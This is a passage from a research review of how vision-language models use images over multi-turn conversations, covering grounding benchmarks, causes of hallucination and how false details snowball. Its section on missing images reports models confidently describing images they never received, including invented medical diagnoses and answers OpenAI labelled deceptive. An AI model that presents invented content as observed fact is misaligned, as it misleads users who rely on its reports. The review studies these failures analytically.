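The tracing experiments described so far used one question or request per image. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly. Salazar and colleagues did the same in their patching experiments, but not in their knockouts. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a false premise leads to an answer like "Max".

A conversation also adds possible routes. When the model writes "There is a dog", the vector for "dog" may pick up the dog's colour from the image, and the KV cache keeps the keys and values computed from that vector. If the user then asks "What colour is it?", the model could get the colour from the visual tokens, the words of the new question, or the earlier reply.

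*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) applies knockout to the second turn of a conversation, cutting either the new question or the new reply off from the image but keeping the keys and values from the earlier turn. A correct second answer would not show that the model could do without visual information, because the earlier text could still contain some.

Kaduri and colleagues tested how much image information the stored vectors for an earlier request can hold. InternVL2 first processed an image with the request "describe the image", then answered yes-or-no questions using only the vectors for that request, some of the visual tokens, or both. Average accuracy was 61% with the request alone, 77% with the request and 2% of the visual tokens, 81% with the request and 5% of them, and 85% with the full image.

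The request's words preserved the general scene much better than specific objects. With those words alone, accuracy fell from 84% to 74% on questions about the type of scene, but from 98% to 57%, close to guessing, on questions about whether an object was present. *VisHead-Spec* (2026) gives similar evidence from a small model that uses a larger model's vectors to predict the larger model's next words. For questions about writing in photographs, the vectors at text positions alone preserved only 30.9% of the image's effect. If the dog did have a collar, the writing on it would probably be hard to recover from earlier text that hadn't mentioned it.

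*Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026) gives two-turn examples in which LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps only some of its visual tokens after the first turn. With one deletion method, the model swapped the text of two street signs in both turns. The paper attributes this to the damaged visual cache. But if the first reply stayed in the dialogue history, the model could also have copied the mistake from there into its second reply. The example does not distinguish between these two routes.

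## What earlier turns contribute, and what is lost when evidence is spread over them

A model can use the earlier turns of a conversation to work out which object the user means. Earlier turns can also make the task harder, because the model has to piece together a question spread over them. Several studies from 2026 measured these effects, some on both commercial and open models.

### Finding the object the user means

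*Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) introduces JAG-D, a benchmark built from 480 Japanese exchanges between a person and a robot. Each case has an image from the robot's viewpoint, an instruction such as "take that mug", and the preceding dialogue. The model has to draw a box around the target object. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

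Given only the image and the instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 63.5% of cases. Adding the dialogue raised this to 79.0%. About half of the instructions were clear on their own, and almost all of the gain came from the others:

| Instruction | Accuracy without dialogue (%) | Accuracy with dialogue (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear on its own | 87.5 | 87.9 | 0.4 |
| Several identical objects in view | 55.2 | 62.1 | 6.9 |
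| Several objects share the named attribute | 52.8 | 67.3 | 14.5 |
| Pronoun, such as "it" | 21.3 | 63.9 | 42.6 |
| Object left unsaid | 24.2 | 84.5 | 60.3 |

The last row covers a common feature of Japanese, in which a speaker can say just "pass" and leave the listener to work out what.

Cecchinato and colleagues conclude that dialogue resolves ambiguity in language much better than ambiguity in the image. Comparing the gains exaggerates this difference, because the model's accuracy without the dialogue was not the same for both. With two identical mugs in view, a guess is right half the time, while "pass" could refer to anything in the room. With the dialogue, the model did about as well on identical objects as on pronouns. Also, 58 of the 232 ambiguous instructions came with a dialogue that deliberately left the target unclear. In one published example, the robot and the person discuss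 two white mugs without settling which one the person wants. The groups are also small, so the gain of 6.9 points amounts to four cases.

A separate test supports the conclusion better. The researchers showed Qwen3-VL the image and the instruction, and asked whether the instruction was ambiguous. The model recognised the ambiguity in every instruction that left the object unsaid and in 96.7% of those that used a pronoun, but in only 32.8% of those where the image showed several identical objects. A missing word is easy to notice in the text, but the model has to use the image to notice a second mug.

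### Which parts of the dialogue help

Extra text might improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content, for example by making the prompt longer. To check, Cecchinato and colleagues changed the dialogue while keeping the image and the instruction the same. These are the results for Qwen3-VL on the ambiguous instructions:

| Dialogue | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.4 |
| Original, with an irrelevant line after each turn | 66.4 |
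| Turns in random order | 64.7 |
| Last two turns only | 62.9 |
| Turns in reverse order | 60.8 |
| First two turns only | 48.7 |
| None | 37.9 |
| Irrelevant dialogue of the same length | 37.9 |
| Neutral acknowledgements | 36.2 |

Irrelevant dialogue removed the whole gain, so the model was using what the speakers said. Shuffling the turns lowered performance by only 4.7 points, probably because the useful part is often a description, such as "the black electronic device", which means the same wherever it appears. Order should matter more when a conversation moves between several objects, since "it" then usually refers to the last one mentioned.

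GPT-5.1 wrote the JAG-D dialogues and native speakers corrected them, so they may be tidier than real speech. In *MM-Conv*, Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues (2026) recorded 6.7 hours of spontaneous conversation in virtual apartments. Pronouns made up about half of the main speakers' references to objects. Qwen2.5-VL located the right object for 5.9% of pronouns without the preceding dialogue and 30.4% with it.

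The researchers then split the task in two. Qwen2.5-VL first used the dialogue, without the image, to rewrite each reference as an explicit description, such as "the wall painting" for "it". The model then looked for the described object in the image. This raised accuracy on pronouns to 50.3%, so the model could work out many references that it missed when it had to interpret the dialogue and search the image in one step.

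Earlier dialogue can also reduce accuracy when a reference is already clear. In the same study, people clicked on the object they thought the speaker meant. Seeing the earlier dialogue raised their accuracy on pronouns from 37% to 55%, but lowered it on full descriptions from 73% to 62%. When Florence-2, an older and smaller model, received the dialogue, its accuracy on full descriptions fell from 46.3% to 28.0%, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose slightly.

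### Splitting the question and splitting the image

In these tests, the instruction came at the end and the whole image was available. Users also add details over several messages or send more than one picture. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied a text-only version of this problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 language models turn by turn. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six tasks, such as writing code.

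A benchmark designer can split the picture across turns as well as the question. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Layered-VQA, a benchmark that measures the effect of each split separately. It has 300 questions about 93 scenes, each supplied as a stack of transparent layers. One layer holds the background, and each of the others holds one object in its original position on a full-size canvas. Stacking the layers reproduces the scene exactly.

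The umbrella photograph would have four layers, for the background, the woman, the umbrella and the dog. The question "What colour is the animal next to the woman?" might become "I'd like to know a colour", "It's the colour of an animal" and "The animal is next to the woman". The researchers could then deliver either the question or the image in pieces, in one turn or over several. These are the average accuracies of eleven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters:

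| Delivery | Question in pieces, image whole (%) | Image in layers, question whole (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing split | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| All pieces in one turn | 56.3 | 41.7 |
| One piece per turn | 46.0 | 31.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 53.0 | 41.5 |
| One piece per turn, then the complete question or image | 66.8 | 65.9 |

Splitting the question within a single turn lowered the score by 4.1 points, and splitting the image within a single turn lowered it by 18.7. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered the score by about 10 more points in both cases.

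The title *Composition, Not Conversation* therefore overstates the results. Splitting the image caused the largest single loss, but spreading the evidence over several turns also lowered scores considerably. When the whole image was available from the start and only the question arrived in pieces, the turns accounted for 10.3 of the 14.4 points lost.

Repeating the earlier layers at every turn brought accuracy back to 41.5%, almost exactly the score for showing all the layers at once. This recovered the accuracy lost by spreading the layers over several turns, but not the accuracy lost by splitting the image into layers, so keeping track of earlier layers was only part of the models' difficulty.

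Showing the whole image at the end raised accuracy by 34.3 points over the layer-by-layer version, to about 6 points above the 60.4% baseline. Restating the complete question after a split question also raised accuracy about 6 points above the baseline, so some of the gain from showing the whole image is unrelated to reassembling the scene. The rest of the gain suggests that the earlier turns did little lasting damage, since the models could still answer well once they had the complete scene.

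### Why separate layers are harder

Showing the layers instead of the image lowered accuracy most on questions about how objects relate to each other, including counting questions. The drop was 25.9 points on these, compared with 12.6 on questions about a single object. It also grew with the number of layers, from 5.0 points for scenes with two layers to 26.9 for scenes with six.

One likely reason is that image encoders usually process each picture separately. When the dog and the woman beside it appear in the whole photograph, the dog's visual tokens can include information about the woman before they reach the language model. When the two are in separate layers, the language model has to compare their positions itself.

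Teja and colleagues also gave the models only the layers needed to answer the question, such as the dog and the woman for "Is the dog to the left of the woman?" Accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 41.7% for the full set of layers and 60.4% for the whole image. Removing irrelevant layers therefore helped, but most of the loss came from separating the objects.

Models may also handle separate layers badly because they rarely saw such pictures in training. Teja and colleagues argue against this explanation because adding all the layers to the whole image lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. That test isn't conclusive, since a model given the whole image can ignore the layers. It does suggest that supplying the whole image alongside the crops is a safe approach for systems that crop images or retrieve parts of them.

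The order of the layers also mattered, with accuracy at 41.0% when the needed layers came last and 26.5% when they came first. The paper attributes this to early layers arriving before the question, but the schedule in its appendix puts the question first in both conditions. A preference for recent evidence fits better. It would also fit the JAG-D result that the last two turns were more useful than the first two, although recent turns may simply contain more relevant information.

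Pairing each part of the question with the layers it referred to did not help. The models scored 34.4% with matching pairs and 36.5% with mismatched ones.

Gemini-3.7-Flash, the best commercial model in the study, dropped only slightly, from 86.2% with the whole image to 85.0% with all the layers in one turn and 83.6% with one layer per turn. GPT-5.6-Luna dropped more, from 69.3% to 64.2% and then 62.1%. The commercial models graded their own answers, while the open models' scores come from a majority vote of all eleven, so the two groups' scores are not strictly comparable. Each model's drop is more reliable because the same grader scored all three conditions.

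Presenting an image in layers is also far from natural dialogue, because a user who asks about the umbrella photograph uploads all of it, and it remains available to the model for the rest of the conversation. The drop in performance when the question is spread over several turns is more relevant to chat assistants.

### When the image stays in view

In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose on video questions when clues are spread over turns. In each of the 10,023 questions, a model must identify an object, an action or a moment from two to seven true clues. The model receives 24 frames at the start and keeps them throughout. Across 18 models, average accuracy was 50.0% when the clues came as a list in one turn and 39.3% when they came one per turn. This drop of 10.7 points is close to the 10.3-point drop caused by turns in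 Layered-VQA.

Every model did worse with one clue per turn, including the commercial ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 61.4% to 49.8%, Grok-4.3 from 64.9% to 59.7%, and o3 from 62.0% to 58.2%. Gemini's results on Layered-VQA therefore don't show that strong models in general have overcome the problem. (Suresh and colleagues did not test Gemini.)

Part of the loss comes from the model's own replies. When the researchers deleted those replies and kept only the user's turns, accuracy rose for all six models they tested, by between 2.4 and 12.1 points. InternVL3.5-14B went from 40.4% to 52.5%, most of the way to the 57.0% it scored with everything in one paragraph. For LLaVA-Video-7B, deleting the replies recovered only 2.4 of about 9 lost points, so splitting the user's message must also lower accuracy. *Layered-VQA* also kept the model's replies in the history, which may explain some of the losses it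 reported.

*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) reports that five open models hallucinated more and had lower coverage when they received the conversation history.

Earlier replies can't be deleted when the next question depends on them. *RegionReasoner* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this dependence with conversations in which the model draws a box at each turn and later questions refer to earlier boxes. A user might ask for the woman, and then for the animal to the right of the box around her. On one of the two test sets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 65.5 in the first turn to 25.9 in the seventh.

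This does not isolate how much additional turns hurt performance. Later rounds used the model's own boxes, so a wrong box for the woman could also ruin the search for the dog. The conversations averaged only about three turns, so few reached the seventh round.

The team also trained a version of the model to write out the coordinates of the earlier box in its reasoning before answering. Its average score over all rounds was 78.9, compared with 74.8 for the same training without this requirement. On single questions the gain was smaller, from 87.9 to 88.6. Like the rewritten pronouns in *MM-Conv*, the written coordinates make explicit what the new question refers to.

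Sometimes the model has to obtain the evidence itself. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked eight models to pick out the right dog, basket or abstract shape from a set of pictures. In some conditions, the model first received a description and could then ask follow-up questions to refine or correct its choice. Accuracy was lowest when the model received no description and had to learn everything by asking yes-or-no questions.

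That condition is harder partly because each answer carries little information. Even a perfect questioner usually needs about four questions to pick out one of 13 dogs. But the models also did worse than people when they had more information. At best, Gemini-3.1-Pro was 6.8 points below the human baseline and GPT-5.5 was 25.3 points below.

### Right answers with the wrong evidence

In one Layered-VQA condition, the models received the whole image with all its layers and had to list the layers that supported their answer. The open models answered 58.7% of the questions correctly, but got both the answer and the list right on only 9.0%.

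The scoring is strict, since one missing or extra layer makes the whole list wrong. Only 14.1% of the lists were right. If the lists had nothing to do with the answers, both would be right in about 0.587 × 0.141 = 8.3% of cases, which is close to the 9.0% observed. A list was therefore only slightly more likely to be right when the answer was right. The commercial models did better. Gemini-3.7-Flash got both parts right 47.4% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Luna did so 34.8% of the time.

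A wrong list doesn't prove that the model used the wrong part of the image, because a model's account of what influenced its reply can be inaccurate. The layer-by-layer conversations provide a check that doesn't depend on those accounts. If a reply describes the dog as brown before the dog's layer arrives, the colour can't have come from that layer.

*Composition, Not Conversation* gives two figures for how often this happened. The main text reports 39.3% of correct answers in the conditions that split only the image. The conclusion reports "nearly three in ten", which the appendix calculates across all seven conditions where layers arrived over several turns. Excluding the early answers in those conditions lowers accuracy from 40.1% to 28.7%, so early answers make up 28% of the correct ones.

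The different sets of conditions don't fully explain the gap, because the appendix text gives 35.2% for the image-only conditions while the table beside it gives 39.3%. The table also shows overall accuracy falling from 42.0% to 27.0%, which would make the early share 36%. The paper therefore supports a range of roughly 28% to 39%.

The models gave these early answers partly because the instructions told them to answer as soon as they could. Later evidence may also have supported an early guess. A model that guessed "brown" in the second turn could have checked the dog's layer in the fourth and kept its answer. The figures show how often the models could reach the right answer without the evidence, as the early question-only tests did for VisDial, but not how often they ignored the evidence once they had it.

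Suresh and colleagues tested whether the final answer depended on the evidence in the video. They greyed out the frames that showed the relevant events, and in a separate run greyed out the same number of other frames. A model that relies on the relevant frames should do much worse in the first run. Accuracy was 15.0 points lower in that run when all the clues came in one paragraph, but only 5.7 points lower when they came one per turn.

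Deleting the model's earlier replies brought the difference back to 13.7 points. The frames had been available throughout, so the replies had apparently reduced the model's use of them. The effect varied between models, and o3 still showed a difference of 15.7 points with its replies left in.

A model can also give the same answer after the evidence for it has gone. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes a test that replaced the object a question asked about with a different one, as if the dog in the umbrella photograph had become a cat. The right answer was then always "no", but six open models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, LLaVA-1.5-7B most often. Among the newer Qwen3-VL models, the version with 32 billion parameters answered "yes" more often (35%) than the one with 4 billion (27%).

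## Why a single reply describes things that are not there

Suppose a user uploads the umbrella photograph for the model to describe, and its first reply mentions a collar that the dog isn't wearing. The encoder may have blurred the dog's neck. The model may have added a collar because dogs in photographs often wear one, or because the word is likely in any text about a dog. The upload may also have failed, leaving the model with no photograph. The reply reads the same in every case, so researchers have to change one thing at a time to find the cause.

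### Details lost in the encoder

In an encoder error, the visual tokens lack the detail that the reply needs. Each visual token in Qwen3-VL covers 32 by 32 pixels. If a dog's neck is 60 pixels wide, a row of about two tokens covers its width, along with some of the background. If those tokens don't record whether there is a leather collar, whatever the language model writes about a collar is a guess.

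One test is to enlarge the relevant part of the image and repeat the question. If the answer improves, the original tokens probably lacked the detail, although cropping also removes other objects that may have misled the model. Böhle and colleagues instead kept the whole image and changed only the number of tokens. With fewer tokens, scores fell much more on charts and documents than on general questions, so losing detail matters more for reading small print than for identifying a dog's colour.

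In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5 on HallusionBench, the benchmark that sorts errors by cause. About 42% of the errors were misperceptions of the image, 35% came from the language prior, and 23% were mixed. The share of misperceptions is probably higher because HallusionBench includes visual illusions. Misperceptions can also arise after the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so the shares may be different for current models.

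### Objects that usually appear together

In a co-occurrence error, the model names an absent object because it often accompanies something in the image. POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, tests this by choosing the absent objects in three ways. Some are random, some are common in the whole dataset, and some often appear with the objects in that particular image. The precision and recall that Zhao and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 imply these rates of false "yes" answers:

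| Absent object | Beam search (%) | Sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 7 |
| Common in the dataset | 6 | 11 |
| Often seen with objects in the image | 9 | 18 |

Beam search compares several partial replies and keeps the most probable, while sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. With either method, the model was most likely to say "yes" to objects that fit the scene. Objects that fit many scenes also tend to be common, but frequency alone doesn't explain the errors, because the rate of "yes" answers still rises from the second row to the third.

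POPE doesn't show where in the model the association arises. LLaVA's image encoder was trained on captioned pictures and its language model on text, and dogs and collars often appear together in both kinds of data.

### Language priors that outweigh the image

In a language prior error, the visual tokens contain the evidence, but the model's expectations from text outweigh it. The usual test keeps the question the same and changes the image so that the right answer changes. *Seeing without Looking* did this by swapping objects in the images, and all six open models often still answered "yes".

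*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a reason why training allows this. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has an average loss of H(A | Q), the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. The best model that uses the image has a loss of H(A | Q, V). The difference is the information that the image adds:

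I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose 90% of the dogs in the training questions wear a collar, and the image always shows whether they do. Ignoring the image then adds 0.47 bits per question to the training loss, compared with 1 bit if half the dogs wore one. At 99%, it adds only 0.08 bits, so training does little to make the model use the image when answering.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) showed how predictable such answers can be. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only language model on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without any X-rays. On a held-out test set, it outscored all the leading image models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

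They also removed the images from six benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. That figure overstates how much the text reveals, because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without them, or 71% of its normal accuracy. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, and GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its accuracy above that level.

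The team then removed every MicroVQA question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions, although three models guessing at random would also have removed about half. With the images restored, the models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% on those 240 questions, about the level of chance, so seeing the image rarely corrected a wrong answer. The models may have given more weight to what they expected from the text than to the image, or the microscope pictures may have been too hard to interpret. After the same filtering, the models still scored 67% to 73% on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level problems, so they can use an image when the text doesn't give them the answer.

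### Answers about missing images

Asadi and colleagues call a reply a "mirage" when it confidently describes an image the model never received. They tested for this by sending 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without an image. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described nonexistent details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding benchmark-style instructions raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones.

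The invented details can be serious. Gemini-3-Pro was asked to diagnose a missing medical image, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered the two combined, and melanoma and a severe type of heart attack came up often. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

OpenAI measured the same problem by removing the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to its system card for GPT-5 (2025), the older reasoning model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking did so 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with important content missing and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

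Differences between the two tests may explain why the 9% is so far from the rates in *Mirage*. OpenAI's test closely resembles the training, and its count of deceptive answers may leave out some confident descriptions that Asadi and colleagues would include. They also tested versions of GPT-5 with reasoning switched off.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 93.8% on requests with missing context, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test includes missing images and other kinds of missing input.

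An image can also be present but not help answer the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples that included unrelated, blank and noisy images. The mirage rate ranged from 57.3% to 75.0% across the models.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes a model that answered questions even when its image was blank or was the wrong image of the right kind. Further training stopped it from answering about blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, and the model also began to decline some questions it could have answered. Some of the errors with wrong images may be unavoidable. If a user asks "What colour is the dog?" and the system attaches a photograph of another dog by mistake, nothing in the input reveals the mix-up.

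It is harder to tell whether a model ignored an image it received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's replies to the same question with and without the image, but treats the result only as a proxy. If both replies call the dog in a photo brown, the model may have guessed both times, or it may have used the photo when it had it and guessed correctly without it.

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell below the mirage level in 23 of 30 MMMU-Pro subjects and rose above it in five. They infer that the model works differently when it behaves as if it has an image. The instruction may instead have made it more cautious or led it to reason less. Either way, benchmark designers who ask models to guess will miss some of the questions that models can answer without the image.

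### Fading dependence on the image

Several studies report that a model depends less on the image as its reply grows, and some conclude that this causes hallucinations late in a reply. To measure the dependence, Zhao and colleagues ran the model twice at each step, once normally and once with the visual features set to zero. The contrastive score of a word w is

Δ(w) = log P(w | image, text so far) − log P(w | no image, text so far)

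If "brown" has a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.2 without it, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1. Δ is 0 for a word that is equally probable in both runs.

On 30 COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5's average score fell from 0.39 in the first half of its captions to 0.07 in the second. This means the image made a typical word about 1.5 times as probable in the first half but only 1.07 times as probable in the second. The average score for Shikra, another small model from 2023, fell from 1.13 to 0.41. A third model, InstructBLIP, scored close to 0 throughout. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the way InstructBLIP connects images to text, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is ignoring the image.

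The score can fall even when the reply stays accurate, because both runs contain the words already written. At the start of a caption, only the image can make "dog" probable. After "A brown dog sits beside a woman. The", the word "dog" might have a probability of 0.90 with the image and 0.85 without it, giving a score of 0.06. The word is still correct, but the model can now predict it from the earlier text. Captions may also end with general remarks that need little visual detail.

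If fading caused hallucination, low scores should predict false words. In a separate test with 100 photographs, Zhao and colleagues compared 115 words for absent objects with 9,282 supported words. The false words scored 0.185 on average, and the supported words scored 0.211. A randomly chosen supported word outscored a randomly chosen false one 57% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Averaging the scores over a caption did not identify captions with errors. The gap of 0.026 is less than a tenth of the 0.32 drop between the halves of LLaVA's captions, so the score depends far more on a word's position than on whether the word is true.

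However, the scores are somewhat related to hallucination. In a test on 50 photographs, 1.60% of words in the lowest-scoring tenth were hallucinations, compared with 0.43% in the second-highest tenth.

### Removing the image partway through

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) tracks attention in eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters as they reason through problems. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell, while attention to the model's own text rose.

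Part of this fall could simply come from the text getting longer. If every token scored equally, 1,024 visual tokens would get 95% of the attention when there were 50 text tokens, but only 49% after the model had written another 1,000.

The researchers therefore also deleted all the visual tokens partway through the reply. These are the scores for Qwen3-VL-32B:

| Image deleted after | WeMath (mathematics) | LogicVista (logic) | MMStar (general) | HallusionBench |
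|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.3 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 75.7 |
| 50 tokens | 67.6 | 27.9 | 56.9 | 74.2 |
| 100 tokens | 70.3 | 35.5 | 60.8 | 75.5 |
| 200 tokens | 73.6 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 75.6 |
| 300 tokens | 73.9 | 47.5 | 61.8 | 75.6 |

On HallusionBench, removing the image after 50 tokens lowered the model's score by only 1.5 points, apparently because the model had already extracted most of the information it needed. On LogicVista, removing the image after 200 tokens still lowered the score by 5.6 points, although attention to the image had peaked long before. The model can therefore still rely on the image when attention to it is low.

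The lower rows make late deletion look safer than it is because they include replies that ended before the deletion. For example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL wrote an average of only 109 tokens on HallusionBench.

Deleting the visual tokens leaves the stored vectors of the earlier text in place, and these vectors may contain visual information that the words don't express. In the contrastive test, the run without the image has no such information, so only the written words can reduce the difference between the two runs.

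A better test would delete the visual tokens just before the model writes words that make a new claim about the image, such as the first mention of the collar. If the model still needed the image, errors would increase. If it had stopped using the image too early, deletion would change little, but errors would be common with or without it. If the text already held the necessary information, deletion would also change little, but most claims would be true.

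Researchers could then keep the earlier words but use causal patching to replace their vectors with ones computed without the image. A drop in accuracy would show that the vectors held information missing from the words. Researchers could also ask about the same detail at the beginning of one reply and the end of another, so that they don't mistake differences in difficulty between details for fading.

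### Longer reasoning

The evidence doesn't show that longer reasoning generally increases or reduces hallucination, partly because these studies did not vary length alone. Peng, Lv and Hu (2026), in *ReGround*, measured how widely models spread their attention over the image, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of image attention that goes to visual token i. In 2,510 samples from four benchmarks, the spread narrowed during reasoning 98.0% of the time and widened again 94.4% of the time when the model received the image a second time. Narrower attention can be a good sign, though. To check for a collar, a model should move from the whole photograph to the dog's neck, which lowers H. Peng and colleagues treat entropy as a proxy and not a direct measure of grounding.

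In tests of accuracy, asking the model to reflect on its written reasoning helped much less than also showing it the image again. More text can't restore a detail that the earlier text left out. A second look could also make answers worse if the prompt didn't specify what to check, because the model sometimes abandoned a correct answer.

A model can score better after reasoning without making better use of the image. Asadi and colleagues found that extended thinking raised accuracy both with and without images. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. The small model that Yang and colleagues trained, for example, did better on V* when it learned to write out objects and their positions before answering.

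Long replies can also result from missing visual information. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed the visual tokens from the last 15 layers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, its average reply on HallusionBench grew from 109 to 268 tokens and its score fell from 74.6 to 68.0. In ordinary use, a blurred detail could likewise cause both a longer reply and a wrong answer, even if the extra length did not contribute to the error.

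## How a false detail spreads through a conversation

When a model finishes a reply, the chat software adds it to the dialogue history, and the model generates its next reply from the longer history. In symbols, the next reply comes from the distribution

P(Aₜ | I, Hₜ, Qₜ)

where the history Hₜ now includes the model's own earlier replies, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁. Nothing in Hₜ marks which of those replies the image supported, so a false statement can influence the next reply in the same way as a true one.

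In the umbrella scene, the error starts when the user asks "What is written on its collar?" The dog has no collar, but the model answers "Max". Suppose the user then asks "Is it a stray?" The photograph doesn't show whether it is, but the conversation history now includes a dog with a name on its collar. The model might reply "No, Max has a collar with his name on it, so he must have an owner." The model has now stated outright that the dog has a collar, which its first reply only implied, and has inferred an owner from it. If the user then asks who the owner is, the obvious answer is the woman beside the dog. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, which makes the error hard to notice.

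To show that an earlier error caused a later wrong reply, researchers have to ask the same question about the same image with and without that error in the conversation history. A wrong reply late in a conversation doesn't prove snowballing, because the late question may be harder.

Average error rates can also hide the effect. Suppose a model gets 10% of replies wrong after a correct reply and 60% wrong after a wrong one. Its error rate would be 10% in the first turn, 15% in the second and 17.5% in the third, and would never rise above 20%. These fairly low averages would not show that the errors come in runs.

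### Invented objects in a guessing game

In an early study, *I've Seen Things You People Wouldn't Believe*, Testoni and Bernardi (2021) found runs of errors in GuessWhat?!, a game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to find out which object in a photograph the other has in mind. They had four models ask up to five questions per game and counted the questions that mentioned objects missing from the photograph. Such questions were rare in the first turn and more common later. Between 24% and 39% of the turns with an invented object came in consecutive pairs, compared with 8% when people asked the questions.

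Invented objects appeared in consecutive questions more often than chance alone would predict. One of the models, GDSE, invented an object in about 30% of its games. If those inventions had been spread independently across five questions, about 11% would have been next to another one, but 35% were. However, some photographs are probably harder for a model than others, which could also lead to inventions in consecutive questions.

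The inventions often followed a "no", and Testoni and Bernardi suggest that the models failed to use negative answers. But part of this pattern would be expected anyway, because a question about an absent object should get a "no". When a model asks about absent objects several times in a row, every such question after the first should therefore follow a "no".

### Scripted false descriptions

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, made the comparison directly with a test set called MMHalSnowball. It has 4,973 questions about real photographs. For each one, ChatGPT wrote a description of the photograph with a false detail that would lead to a wrong answer. The researchers put this description in the history as the model's own first reply and then asked the question. They also asked it with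 no history, after a correct description, and after an irrelevant exchange. These are the accuracies of three open models:

| Model | No history (%) | Correct description (%) | Irrelevant exchange (%) | False description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 20.0 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 |

The irrelevant exchange lowered accuracy by only a few points, so an extra turn can't explain the large drop in the last column. The correct description raised accuracy well above the level with the image alone. The models apparently took the answer from the text whenever it contained one, even if that answer was wrong.

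The flip rate measures how often the false description changed a correct answer:

flip rate = (questions answered correctly alone, but with the scripted false answer after the description) / (questions answered correctly alone)

The flip rate was 78.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 23.3% for GPT-4V, the only commercial model in the study. GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 52.0%, and some of its replies pointed out and corrected the earlier mistake. This drop probably understates the effect, because GPT-4V also refused to answer about 12% of the questions when they came without a history. Flip rates reached nearly 100% in some cases when the description invented an object, and were lower for false relations between objects.

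A description written to support a wrong answer may mislead a model more than an incidental error would. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test using errors that GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 had made themselves when describing images. They asked each model about its own errors and looked at the questions it could answer correctly when asked without the earlier description. More than 59% of the answers repeated the earlier mistake, so the effect does not depend on scripted text.

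### False premises and outdated answers

In *VisDiaHalBench*, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) kept the models' own replies in the history throughout. They edited 5,000 photographs by removing an object, replacing it or changing its colour, and wrote five questions for each. If they turned a red umbrella green, for example, the first question might ask for its colour and the second might ask about something nearby. The third would have a false premise, such as "Who is holding the red umbrella?", and the fourth would follow up on it. The fifth would repeat the first question, this time about the original photograph.

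The third and fourth questions were unanswerable, and the correct response was to say so. GPT-4V did this 38.7% and 17.8% of the time, respectively, and LLaVA less than 1% of the time for both. When these two questions were asked without any earlier turns, GPT-4V's rates rose to 44.2% and 27.4%, but LLaVA's stayed near zero. The false premise alone was therefore enough to mislead LLaVA, while earlier turns made GPT-4V's errors more frequent. The scoring accepted only exact matches, which understated GPT-4V's accuracy. Human reviewers accepted 44.8% of its answers in a sample of 50 dialogues, compared with an exact-match score of 33.0% on the whole benchmark.

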